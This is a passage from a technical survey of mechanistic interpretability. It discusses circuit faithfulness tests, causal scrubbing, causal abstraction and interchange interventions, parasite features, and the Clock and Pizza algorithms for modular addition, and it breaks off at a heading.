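A score of 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests with a yes-or-no result:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should outscore the model about half the time (between 40% and 60%).
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to the original model's scores.
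- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

The tests covered two compiled circuits and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The discovered circuits' tasks included continuing a repeated sequence (induction), predicting the next variable name in a piece of Python documentation (docstring), and completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year (greater-than).

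| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is the least informative of the three, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every input therefore fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the inputs and 3 below it on the other half passes. The failures on minimality are more serious, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

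These circuits are still far from arbitrary. Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits, a control like random weights for probes. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The evidence supports the claim that these heads matter a great deal for the task, but not that they are exactly the right set.

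### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Most newer circuits come from algorithms that score every edge on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring edges. Measuring the effects exactly takes a separate run for each edge, so edge attribution patching, a popular family of methods, estimates them from gradients.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested whether repeating such a search produces the same circuit. They resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times and ran the search on each new dataset. They scored the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared edges score 0. The average over three models and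 three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges each with that score would share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum score of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which would require the same two circuits to share about 89 edges.

Changing the method made a bigger difference. On the greater-than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one variant produced a circuit of 10 edges and another produced one of 28. The reported overlap of 0.086 means that they shared only 3 edges. The two circuits' outputs differed from the full model's about equally often, 20% and 19% of the time, so a researcher could not have used faithfulness to choose between them.

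Some of this instability comes from the gradient estimates and could be reduced. Wu and colleagues propose a scoring rule that follows an activation's path more closely as the input changes. They prove that it ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, which the previous rule does not always do. In their experiments, circuits from resampled data overlapped with each other at least as much as under the previous rule, and often more. But better estimates can't remove the variation between prompts. Méloux and colleagues also calculated exact effects for GPT-2 small, and an edge's effect still typically varied between prompts by about half its average size.

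This may be partly because the model uses different circuits for differently worded prompts. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between the groups. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing prompts changed circuits less than resampling did, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which could hide such groups.

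Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. This seems too pessimistic, since the two groups suggest that there may be far fewer circuits than templates. Their argument is still a good reason to name the templates when claiming to have found "the" circuit for a task.

### What the benchmarks measure

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark that compares search methods instead of individual circuits. They define faithfulness as

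f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A method finds circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and its score is the area between f and the ideal value of 1, so lower is better. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, the best gradient methods 0.03, and exact patching of each edge 0.02.

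The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right edges. The score is the probability that the method ranks a true edge above a false one, so guessing gets about 0.5. The best gradient method got 0.81, but exact patching got only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and they point out that it tests edges one at a time, which is also why it fails on max(a, b). The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models, but a method can evidently produce very faithful circuits in one network and be worse than guessing at finding the true edges in another.

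*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further notable gains on this benchmark from combining several search methods and from regularisation. However, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that such benchmarks test where a circuit is, not what its parts do. A high score would support the claim that certain heads matter for choosing "Mary", but not the claim that one of them detects repetition and another copies names.

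### Letting the hypothesis choose the ablations

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what the parts of a network do. The researcher draws the supposed algorithm as a small diagram and matches its steps to parts of the network. Causal scrubbing then swaps the activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true.

In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers and should output "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and C doesn't matter. If so, when the input is (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. We can replace C's activation with its value on any input. The algorithm works back from the output to the input, making every replacement the hypothesis allows, with inputs chosen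 at random. If the hypothesis is right, the network's average performance should stay the same.

This solves part of the problem Miller and colleagues describe, because the researcher no longer chooses a replacement separately for each component. It also tests claims about meaning. If A checked whether the first number is greater than 6, swapping its values between an input whose first number is 5 and one whose first number is 8 would cause errors.

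But a wrong hypothesis can pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a network that should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is either 1 or −1. The network computes the correct sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores the last number, causal scrubbing replaces that number at random. In half the cases the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter, 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0, and in another quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis passes. Comparing the errors on individual inputs before and after the replacement would expose it, since half of them change.

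Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between algorithms that always give the same result. A claim that part of a network sorts a list passes whichever sorting algorithm that part uses, unless the diagram includes the intermediate steps. A commenter on the same post suggests treating causal scrubbing as a way to work out one demanding prediction of a hypothesis. This seems right, and it explains both limits, since false hypotheses sometimes make true predictions.

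### Patching a single direction

Researchers also patch parts of an activation, such as its value along one direction v. If h_A and h_B are the activations on inputs A and B, patching v from A into B gives

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along a direction v can change the output as predicted even if the network does not use v to represent anything. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but it does not affect any later layer. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on every real input. So h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0). Let v = (1, 1)/√2. Replacing h_B's component along v with h_A's gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second entry is now 1 instead of 0, so the output changes.

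The first entry of the activation differs between A and B, but no later layer reads it. The second entry is 0 for both. Patching either entry alone, or the whole activation, therefore does nothing. Patching along v changes the output only because it uses the difference in the first entry to switch on the second. A researcher who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that v carries the difference between A and B to the output.

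Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and several co-authors replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first point is plausible, since almost any direction in a large activation will have some part that doesn't affect later layers, so the presence of such a part isn't a good reason to reject a result. The example still shows that a successful patch isn't enough. Researchers can check whether the effect survives when they patch only the part of v that affects later layers, and whether the patched values occur on real inputs.

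### Removing inputs and retraining

Ablation can test attribution methods too, as the Deletion metric does by replacing the highest-ranked pixels. But an image altered in this way is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may do worse for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every image, replace the top-ranked ones with an uninformative value, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They train five times for each setting, and repeat the procedure with randomly chosen pixels as a baseline. If a method ranks pixels well, removing its top pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones. Many popular methods failed to beat this baseline.

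*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later found a similar split when it ran ROAR on small colour images. With Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed, but it fell sooner with other methods, including GradCAM.

These results are harder to interpret than they look, because retraining replaces the network that the attributions were meant to explain. Suppose two features are exact copies and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first highest. When we remove that feature and retrain, the new network uses the second and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues mention this limitation.

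Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have nearly the same values, so a new network can recover most of the information lost when scattered pixels are removed, but not when a solid patch is. This probably helps explain why *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR consistently gives better scores to blurry maps. In the 2021 experiment, smoothing one method's maps was enough to improve its result. ROAR measures how much a new network can learn without the removed pixels, so its results reflect the data as much as the original network.

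### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation can support a claim of necessity, that replacing a component harms the behaviour, or a claim of sufficiency, that the behaviour survives when everything else is replaced. Either claim needs to specify the replacement, the inputs and the measure. For the indirect object circuit, the sufficiency claim is roughly that, on sentences from 15 templates, the circuit's 26 attention heads retain 87% of the average logit difference when all other heads are set to their averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

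Even this version omits GPT-2's MLPs, the layers between its attention layers that process each word position separately. Wang and colleagues left all of them intact. When they ablated every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only in combination with a large part of the network that the circuit diagram doesn't show.

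## Causal abstraction and the problem of too many explanations

Two researchers can agree on which components of a network matter and still disagree about the algorithm those components carry out. Causal abstraction is the field's most formal way to settle such disagreements. A simple algorithm explains a network, under this definition, if intervening on a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding part of the network. This test is much stricter than comparing outputs, because different algorithms can reach the same answers by different steps.

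Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data permit only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence permits only that explanation, apart from harmless relabelling. Several results since 2025 show that an explanation can pass the strict test of causal abstraction without being identifiable.

### One interchange

Consider a task with four inputs, each 0 or 1, grouped into two pairs. The answer is "yes" if the values match in both pairs or differ in both. (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) get "yes", and (1, 1, 0, 1) gets "no". Psychologists use versions of this task with shapes to test abstract reasoning in infants and apes. The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second does), then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

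Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network for this task by hand. In slightly simplified form, it computes

a = |x₁ − x₂| and b = |x₃ − x₄|

y = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

and answers "yes" if y is 0 or less. The proposed explanation is that a stores B₁ and b stores B₂.

To test this, we run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1), which gives a = 0, b = 1 and y = 0.01, so the answer is "no". We then run it on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0), where a = 1, and patch this value of a into the run on the base input. Now a and b are both 1, y is −1.98 and the answer is "yes". Doing the same to the algorithm changes B₁ from "equal" to "unequal". B₂ is already "unequal", so the algorithm also answers "yes". This kind of activation patching is called an interchange intervention, and interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is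 the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. In this network, IIA is 100%.

A rival algorithm could copy x₁ into its only intermediate variable and work out everything else in one step. It gives the right answer on every input, so we can't reject it by looking at outputs. But if we assume that a stores x₁ and repeat the swaps, the network and the algorithm agree only when the source and base have the same second number, which is half the time. The interchange test can therefore distinguish two algorithms that give the same output on every input.

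Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons, so researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that translates an activation into new coordinates. They translate the base and source activations, replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, translate the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. The standard method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a rotation φ that gives a high IIA. On a version of the equality task, it found the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ in a trained network where a search over individual neurons had failed.

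### What happens when any map is allowed

Using a rotation assumes that the network represents the variables linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear representations, and networks don't always use them. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences using a clearly nonlinear code. A researcher who allows only rotations could miss such a mechanism.

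However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if φ can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activation.
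- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these are mild. The paper also proves that, ignoring rounding, the second is almost certain to hold for transformers with random weights. The third could fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word.

The equality task, which has 16 possible inputs, shows roughly why the theorem is true. Suppose a network solves it and keeps all 16 distinct (unlike the hand-built one, where (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give a = 0). We can choose a φ that writes each input's number twice, once in the coordinates for the rival algorithm's variable and once in the rest. Swapping the variable from input 3 into input 14 then gives the code (3, 14). No real input has a mixed code, so we can let φ⁻¹ send it to any unused activation. We pick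 one that leads to the answer the rival algorithm gives after the same swap, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. We do this for all 240 mixed codes. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, and the network already answers correctly there, so the IIA is 100%.

This φ is a lookup table for the rival algorithm. The network contributes only different activations for different inputs and a way to produce each answer. We could "find" another algorithm in the same network by changing the table's 240 entries.

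The paper's abstract describes the result as mapping any network to any algorithm, but the theorem requires both to solve the same task. This requirement matters because no reversible map can change the result of swapping an input with itself. However, a network's failure to meet the requirement would hardly affect the results of an experiment that mostly pairs different inputs.

### Perfect scores on random networks

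The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks with several layers.

Their first experiment used an equality task with vectors instead of single digits and a three-layer network. IIA for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was close to its maximum in every layer with nonlinear maps. Using nonlinear maps therefore removed the apparent evidence about where the network stores its variables. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, though the task has only two possible answers.

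The algorithm that copies the first input stayed near 50% with every map. Geiger and colleagues cite such difficulties as a sign that the maps that the theorem shows to exist are hard to learn, but only one of the three algorithms tested had this difficulty. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, because the activations seemed to contain the first input.

The second experiment used the indirect object task from the circuit research and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. After training, it was lower for the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

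Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map already had near-perfect IIA before any training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

This suggests that a better measure than IIA alone is how much simpler a map can be for the trained network than for a random one. Sutter and colleagues say that the linear result intuitively favours the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't justify this formally. As with probes, a comparison with random weights partly justifies it by showing that training changed something relevant to the algorithm. The comparison doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm. Linear IIA was also sometimes higher than the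 model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

Testing the maps on new inputs provides another check. When the training and test sentences used different names, the nonlinear maps had low IIA on the test set. A lookup table would also fail, because it has no entries for the new names.

### Parasite features

Restricting researchers to linear maps looks like a natural remedy, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also invent a mechanism. With an invertible linear map, swapping a single coordinate changes the base activation h_b to

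h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b))w

where h_s is the source activation, r is the direction from which the map reads and w is the direction along which it writes. The only requirement is that r·w = 1. A map can therefore read one property of the input and write to an unrelated direction that affects the output.

For example, suppose the first entry of an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second entry is −1 for any singular subject, and the model writes a plural verb if this entry is above 0. Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping "woman" into a sentence about a man gives (−1, −1) + 2(1, 1) = (1, 1), so the model writes "are" instead of "is". This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. The paper calls such a spurious link a parasite feature.

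Rotations make this harder because they force r and w to be the same direction, as in ordinary patching along a single direction. With r = w = (1, 1)/√2, the swap reaches only (0, 0), just short of the plural region. But if the entries for gender were −2 and 2, the swap would reach (0, 1) and the verb would change. The paper proves that both kinds of map can find parasites, though the conditions are stricter for rotations.

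The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this was enough to make gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences, and it worked better than a rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, a rotation alone did about as well as the combination. The claim that gender controls the verb's number is easy to refute without any intervention, because a competent model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter".

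The other main experiment is more worrying because it tested a plausible hypothesis. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether 7 + 4 requires carrying a one. If so, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to find it. The model is over 99% accurate at such sums, so its ordinary answers don't refute the claim that it stores the carry.

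*Parasite Features* gives three reasons for doubt, the most convincing of which is that the same kind of map could use the carry to add or subtract any number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible algorithm adds 3 when the ones digits carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model adds 10 in this way. A second is that ablating the two directions the map uses only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. The paper acknowledges that self-repair could hide a larger role for the two directions.

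The third check is to move activations across the plane spanned by the two directions and record how the output changes. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences lie in separate regions, where the model produces the matching verb form. In the two parasitic cases, both groups of inputs lie in one region where the output doesn't change. The paper also emphasises that the reading and writing directions are at right angles in these plots. The positions of the groups seem better evidence, because an invertible change of coordinates can alter an angle but can't move a group from one region to another.

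These checks can expose a parasite but can't prevent the search from finding one. The definition is partly informal because it refers to two "causally independent" directions, and the paper says causal independence is hard to define for a neural network. The subspace patching illusion is a special case in which one of the directions has no effect on the output. Finding a parasite doesn't show that the proposed variable is absent, because Llama could still represent the carry nonlinearly.

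### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The problem in these results might come from searching for maps with gradient descent. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by using networks small enough to check every candidate. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the question is which method it uses.

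They first looked for circuits by deleting every possible set of neurons and connections, and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Next, they labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, such as AND and OR, in every way consistent with the activations. The average circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. Finally, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for where the network might implement them. After discarding redundant variants, they found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

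Other networks also had many explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

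The counts are less alarming than they look. With binary inputs, a neuron that computes A + B takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we draw it between 1 and 2. If later neurons hardly depend on it, both labels fit, and each such neuron doubles the number of explanations. The search also tested each circuit in isolation, so it didn't check whether the whole network relies on that circuit. A completeness test like the one for the indirect object circuit might exclude many of the 85. The 159 mappings would be harder to dismiss this way because they had already passed an interchange test inside the full network.

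Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. This result gives no sign that the problem disappears with size, though it doesn't show how many explanations a language model has. Choosing the smallest circuit would not solve the problem, since an explanation with one more neuron could still be the right one.

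### Which maps and interventions should count?

Philosophers discussed this problem before it became a practical one for neural networks. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the object must also have the right causal structure. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that this requirement isn't enough when the mapping is unrestricted.

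Geiger and colleagues largely accept this. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible map makes the two match, because such a map would in principle let someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm is a good explanation.

Their example is a circuit that compares the first pair of inputs, then computes the final answer directly from all four, without comparing the second pair as a separate step. Its state still contains the second comparison, since one can work it out from the first comparison and the answer. A suitable map therefore turns the circuit into the natural algorithm with B₁ and B₂. But setting B₁ to "unequal" without affecting B₂ requires more than changing one value. We also have to replace the rule that computes the answer with one that ignores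 the first pair.

One could ban such interventions, but Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge an explanation by how well it generalises. A child who uses the natural algorithm to solve the equality task with shapes and faces should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. If the explanation depends on a map that doesn't reflect how the system works, we have little reason to expect this prediction to succeed. They report that linear maps have helped predict how language models behave on new variants of a task.

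This reply is reasonable, but if we accept it, a perfect IIA no longer supports the claim people usually want to make, that the network will keep following the algorithm on new inputs. That claim needs separate tests, and the maps that failed on unfamiliar names show that these can come out negative.

Other researchers have studied which differences between explanations are harmless. A concept may occupy a block of several coordinates, and two networks may arrange the same block differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that one can rearrange the contents of each block in any reversible way, and then move the coordinates around, without breaking any causal abstraction built on those blocks, as long as one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one such abstraction.

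For example, let x₁ and x₂ be bits that represent two different concepts, and define new coordinates y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. In the original coordinates, we can set x₁ to 0 by writing a constant. In the new ones, we have to copy y₂ into y₁, so the value written depends on the other concept. The change of coordinates loses no information, but the two concepts are no longer stored in separate coordinates.

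Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data by transferring edits from one small autoencoder to others trained independently. Only four of the ten others reconstructed the data well enough to be included. In those four, the edited outputs had an error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstructions. The theorem assumes the blocks and a correct abstraction, so it can't be used to choose between explanations. If a parasite feature passed the interchange test exactly, the theorem would preserve it too.

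In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid choosing between explanations by asking only whether two networks share one. They make variants of each network by altering components that supposedly don't matter, and test whether the variants' activations are about as similar across the two networks as within each one. For GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object task, the average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but it relies on linear similarity and on knowing which components are safe to alter.

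### Underspecification and overdetermination

Pragmatists respond that having several explanations isn't a problem if they are useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare it with physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. In the dispute over the subspace patching illusion, defenders of distributed alignment search likewise argued that its explanations still let people predict and control a model.

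This works if the explanations agree on everything they will be used for. The two kinds of mechanics do, but many explanations of networks agree only on the tests that researchers have already run. The directions for the carry in Llama are useful for changing 91 to 81, but if someone ablated them to stop the model from carrying, it would still add almost perfectly. A pragmatist therefore has to name the purpose in advance and test the explanation for that purpose.

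Identifiability can also fail because an explanation is underspecified, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts, at most one of which is correct. For example, the evidence may not show whether a neuron detects doctors or men, or whether a neuron in an XOR network should be labelled OR or AND. The remedy is evidence that distinguishes between the accounts. It also helps to fix the class of alignment maps before seeing the results, and to check that the same class fails on a network with random weights.

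A behaviour is overdetermined if the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce it, like the two components in max(a, b). The statements "a is sufficient" and "b is sufficient" are then both true, so further evidence won't eliminate either. Some of the 85 XOR circuits may be alternatives of this kind. When a behaviour is overdetermined, a researcher needs to ablate the mechanisms together as well as separately, report all of them, and say which ones contribute on ordinary inputs.

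## Predictions and proofs that could have failed

When several explanations fit the evidence, the most useful test is one that only one of them is likely to pass. Suppose two explanations start out equally plausible, and a result has a 90% chance of occurring if the first is true. If it has an 80% chance under the second, observing it moves the odds from 1:1 to only about 1.1:1 in favor of the first. If it has a 1% chance under the second, the odds become 90:1.

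A prediction is therefore riskier the less likely it is under rival accounts. It should also be numerical, because "accuracy will fall" fits a fall to 98% as well as a fall to zero. Researchers should state it before they look at the results, because someone who inspects a hundred statistics will probably find a striking pattern in one of them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to recover a network's internal mechanisms. Falsifiability alone excludes little. The claim that ablating a certain neuron will change the output is falsifiable, but it would be true of most neurons.

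Some of the riskiest predictions concern small networks trained on mathematical tasks. A claim that such a network implements an exact algorithm implies exact numbers, which researchers can check on every possible input.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where 8 hours after 6 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 113 counts as 0. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

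According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The network works with coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

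On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, the answer 3 scores 0.87 and the answer 8 scores −1.

With 113 numbers and k = 1, the answer next to the correct one would score 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from several circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

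Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by inspecting the trained network, so the frequencies were not a prediction. But the algorithm does imply what ablation should do. The network's outputs can contain 56 frequencies, and removing any of the five should hurt performance, while removing any of the others should not. The ablations matched this prediction, and removing everything except the five frequencies even lowered the loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%. In another test, they kept only the ten directions in the network's last hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, which halved the loss. Removing those directions raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give.

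The improvements matter little in practice because the loss was already close to zero, but they are good evidence because removing most of a network's signal usually makes it perform worse. There is no obvious reason why a network that had memorised its answers would depend on only five of 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

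They then used the algorithm to study grokking. One possibility was that the network stumbles on the general solution at the moment its test accuracy jumps. To check, they measured the loss at each point in training in two ways:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies, so it shows how well the general algorithm works so far.
- Excluded loss removes only those frequencies and uses the training pairs, so it shows how much the network still relies on memorisation.

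The restricted loss began to fall thousands of epochs before the jump, whereas it should have stayed high until then if the network had found the solution suddenly. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation (up to epoch 1,400), circuit formation (to 9,400) and cleanup (to 14,000). The jump comes during cleanup, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes what is left of the memorised solution.

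This explains the jump well, but only after the fact, since computing either measure requires the final network's frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come. Later theory addresses why networks learn this solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that the solution maximises the margin, the gap between the correct answer's score and the next best. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a "lottery ticket" mechanism to explain how the frequencies emerge in two-layer networks. Roughly, the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start.

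### A second algorithm on the same circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can put numbers on circles and add them in a different way. They call the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. It has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention makes easy. When they fixed the attention so that it could not depend on the input, the network learned an algorithm they call the Pizza.

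The Pizza takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The formulas for the score of an answer c, for one circle, are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 11 + 5 both equal 4. The Clock formula gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza formula gives it 0.87 for 1 + 3 but 0 for 11 + 5. This is because 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

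The Clock and Pizza formulas can be tested against each other because only the Pizza's score for the correct answer should depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues ran this test with numbers modulo 59, isolating one circle at a time. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as reasonable support for it, so a fit is hard to judge without a rival formula.

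The Pizza algorithm also implies that a single circle should fail on pairs that are nearly opposite. With one circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it was 91.4%, since pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its errors with one circle did not depend on a − b. However, that network's scores varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict, and Zhong and colleagues could only conjecture why.

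The Pizza limits how far the earlier result generalises but doesn't refute it, because that result concerned a network with ordinary attention. As Zhong and colleagues increased attention from none to normal, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Many networks used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves.

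*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes one abstract algorithm despite the differences between networks. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed the description is. The Clock and the Pizza are the same if the description stops at "put the numbers on circles and combine them", but a description that general no longer predicts which sums a network will get wrong.

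### Two accounts of group multiplication

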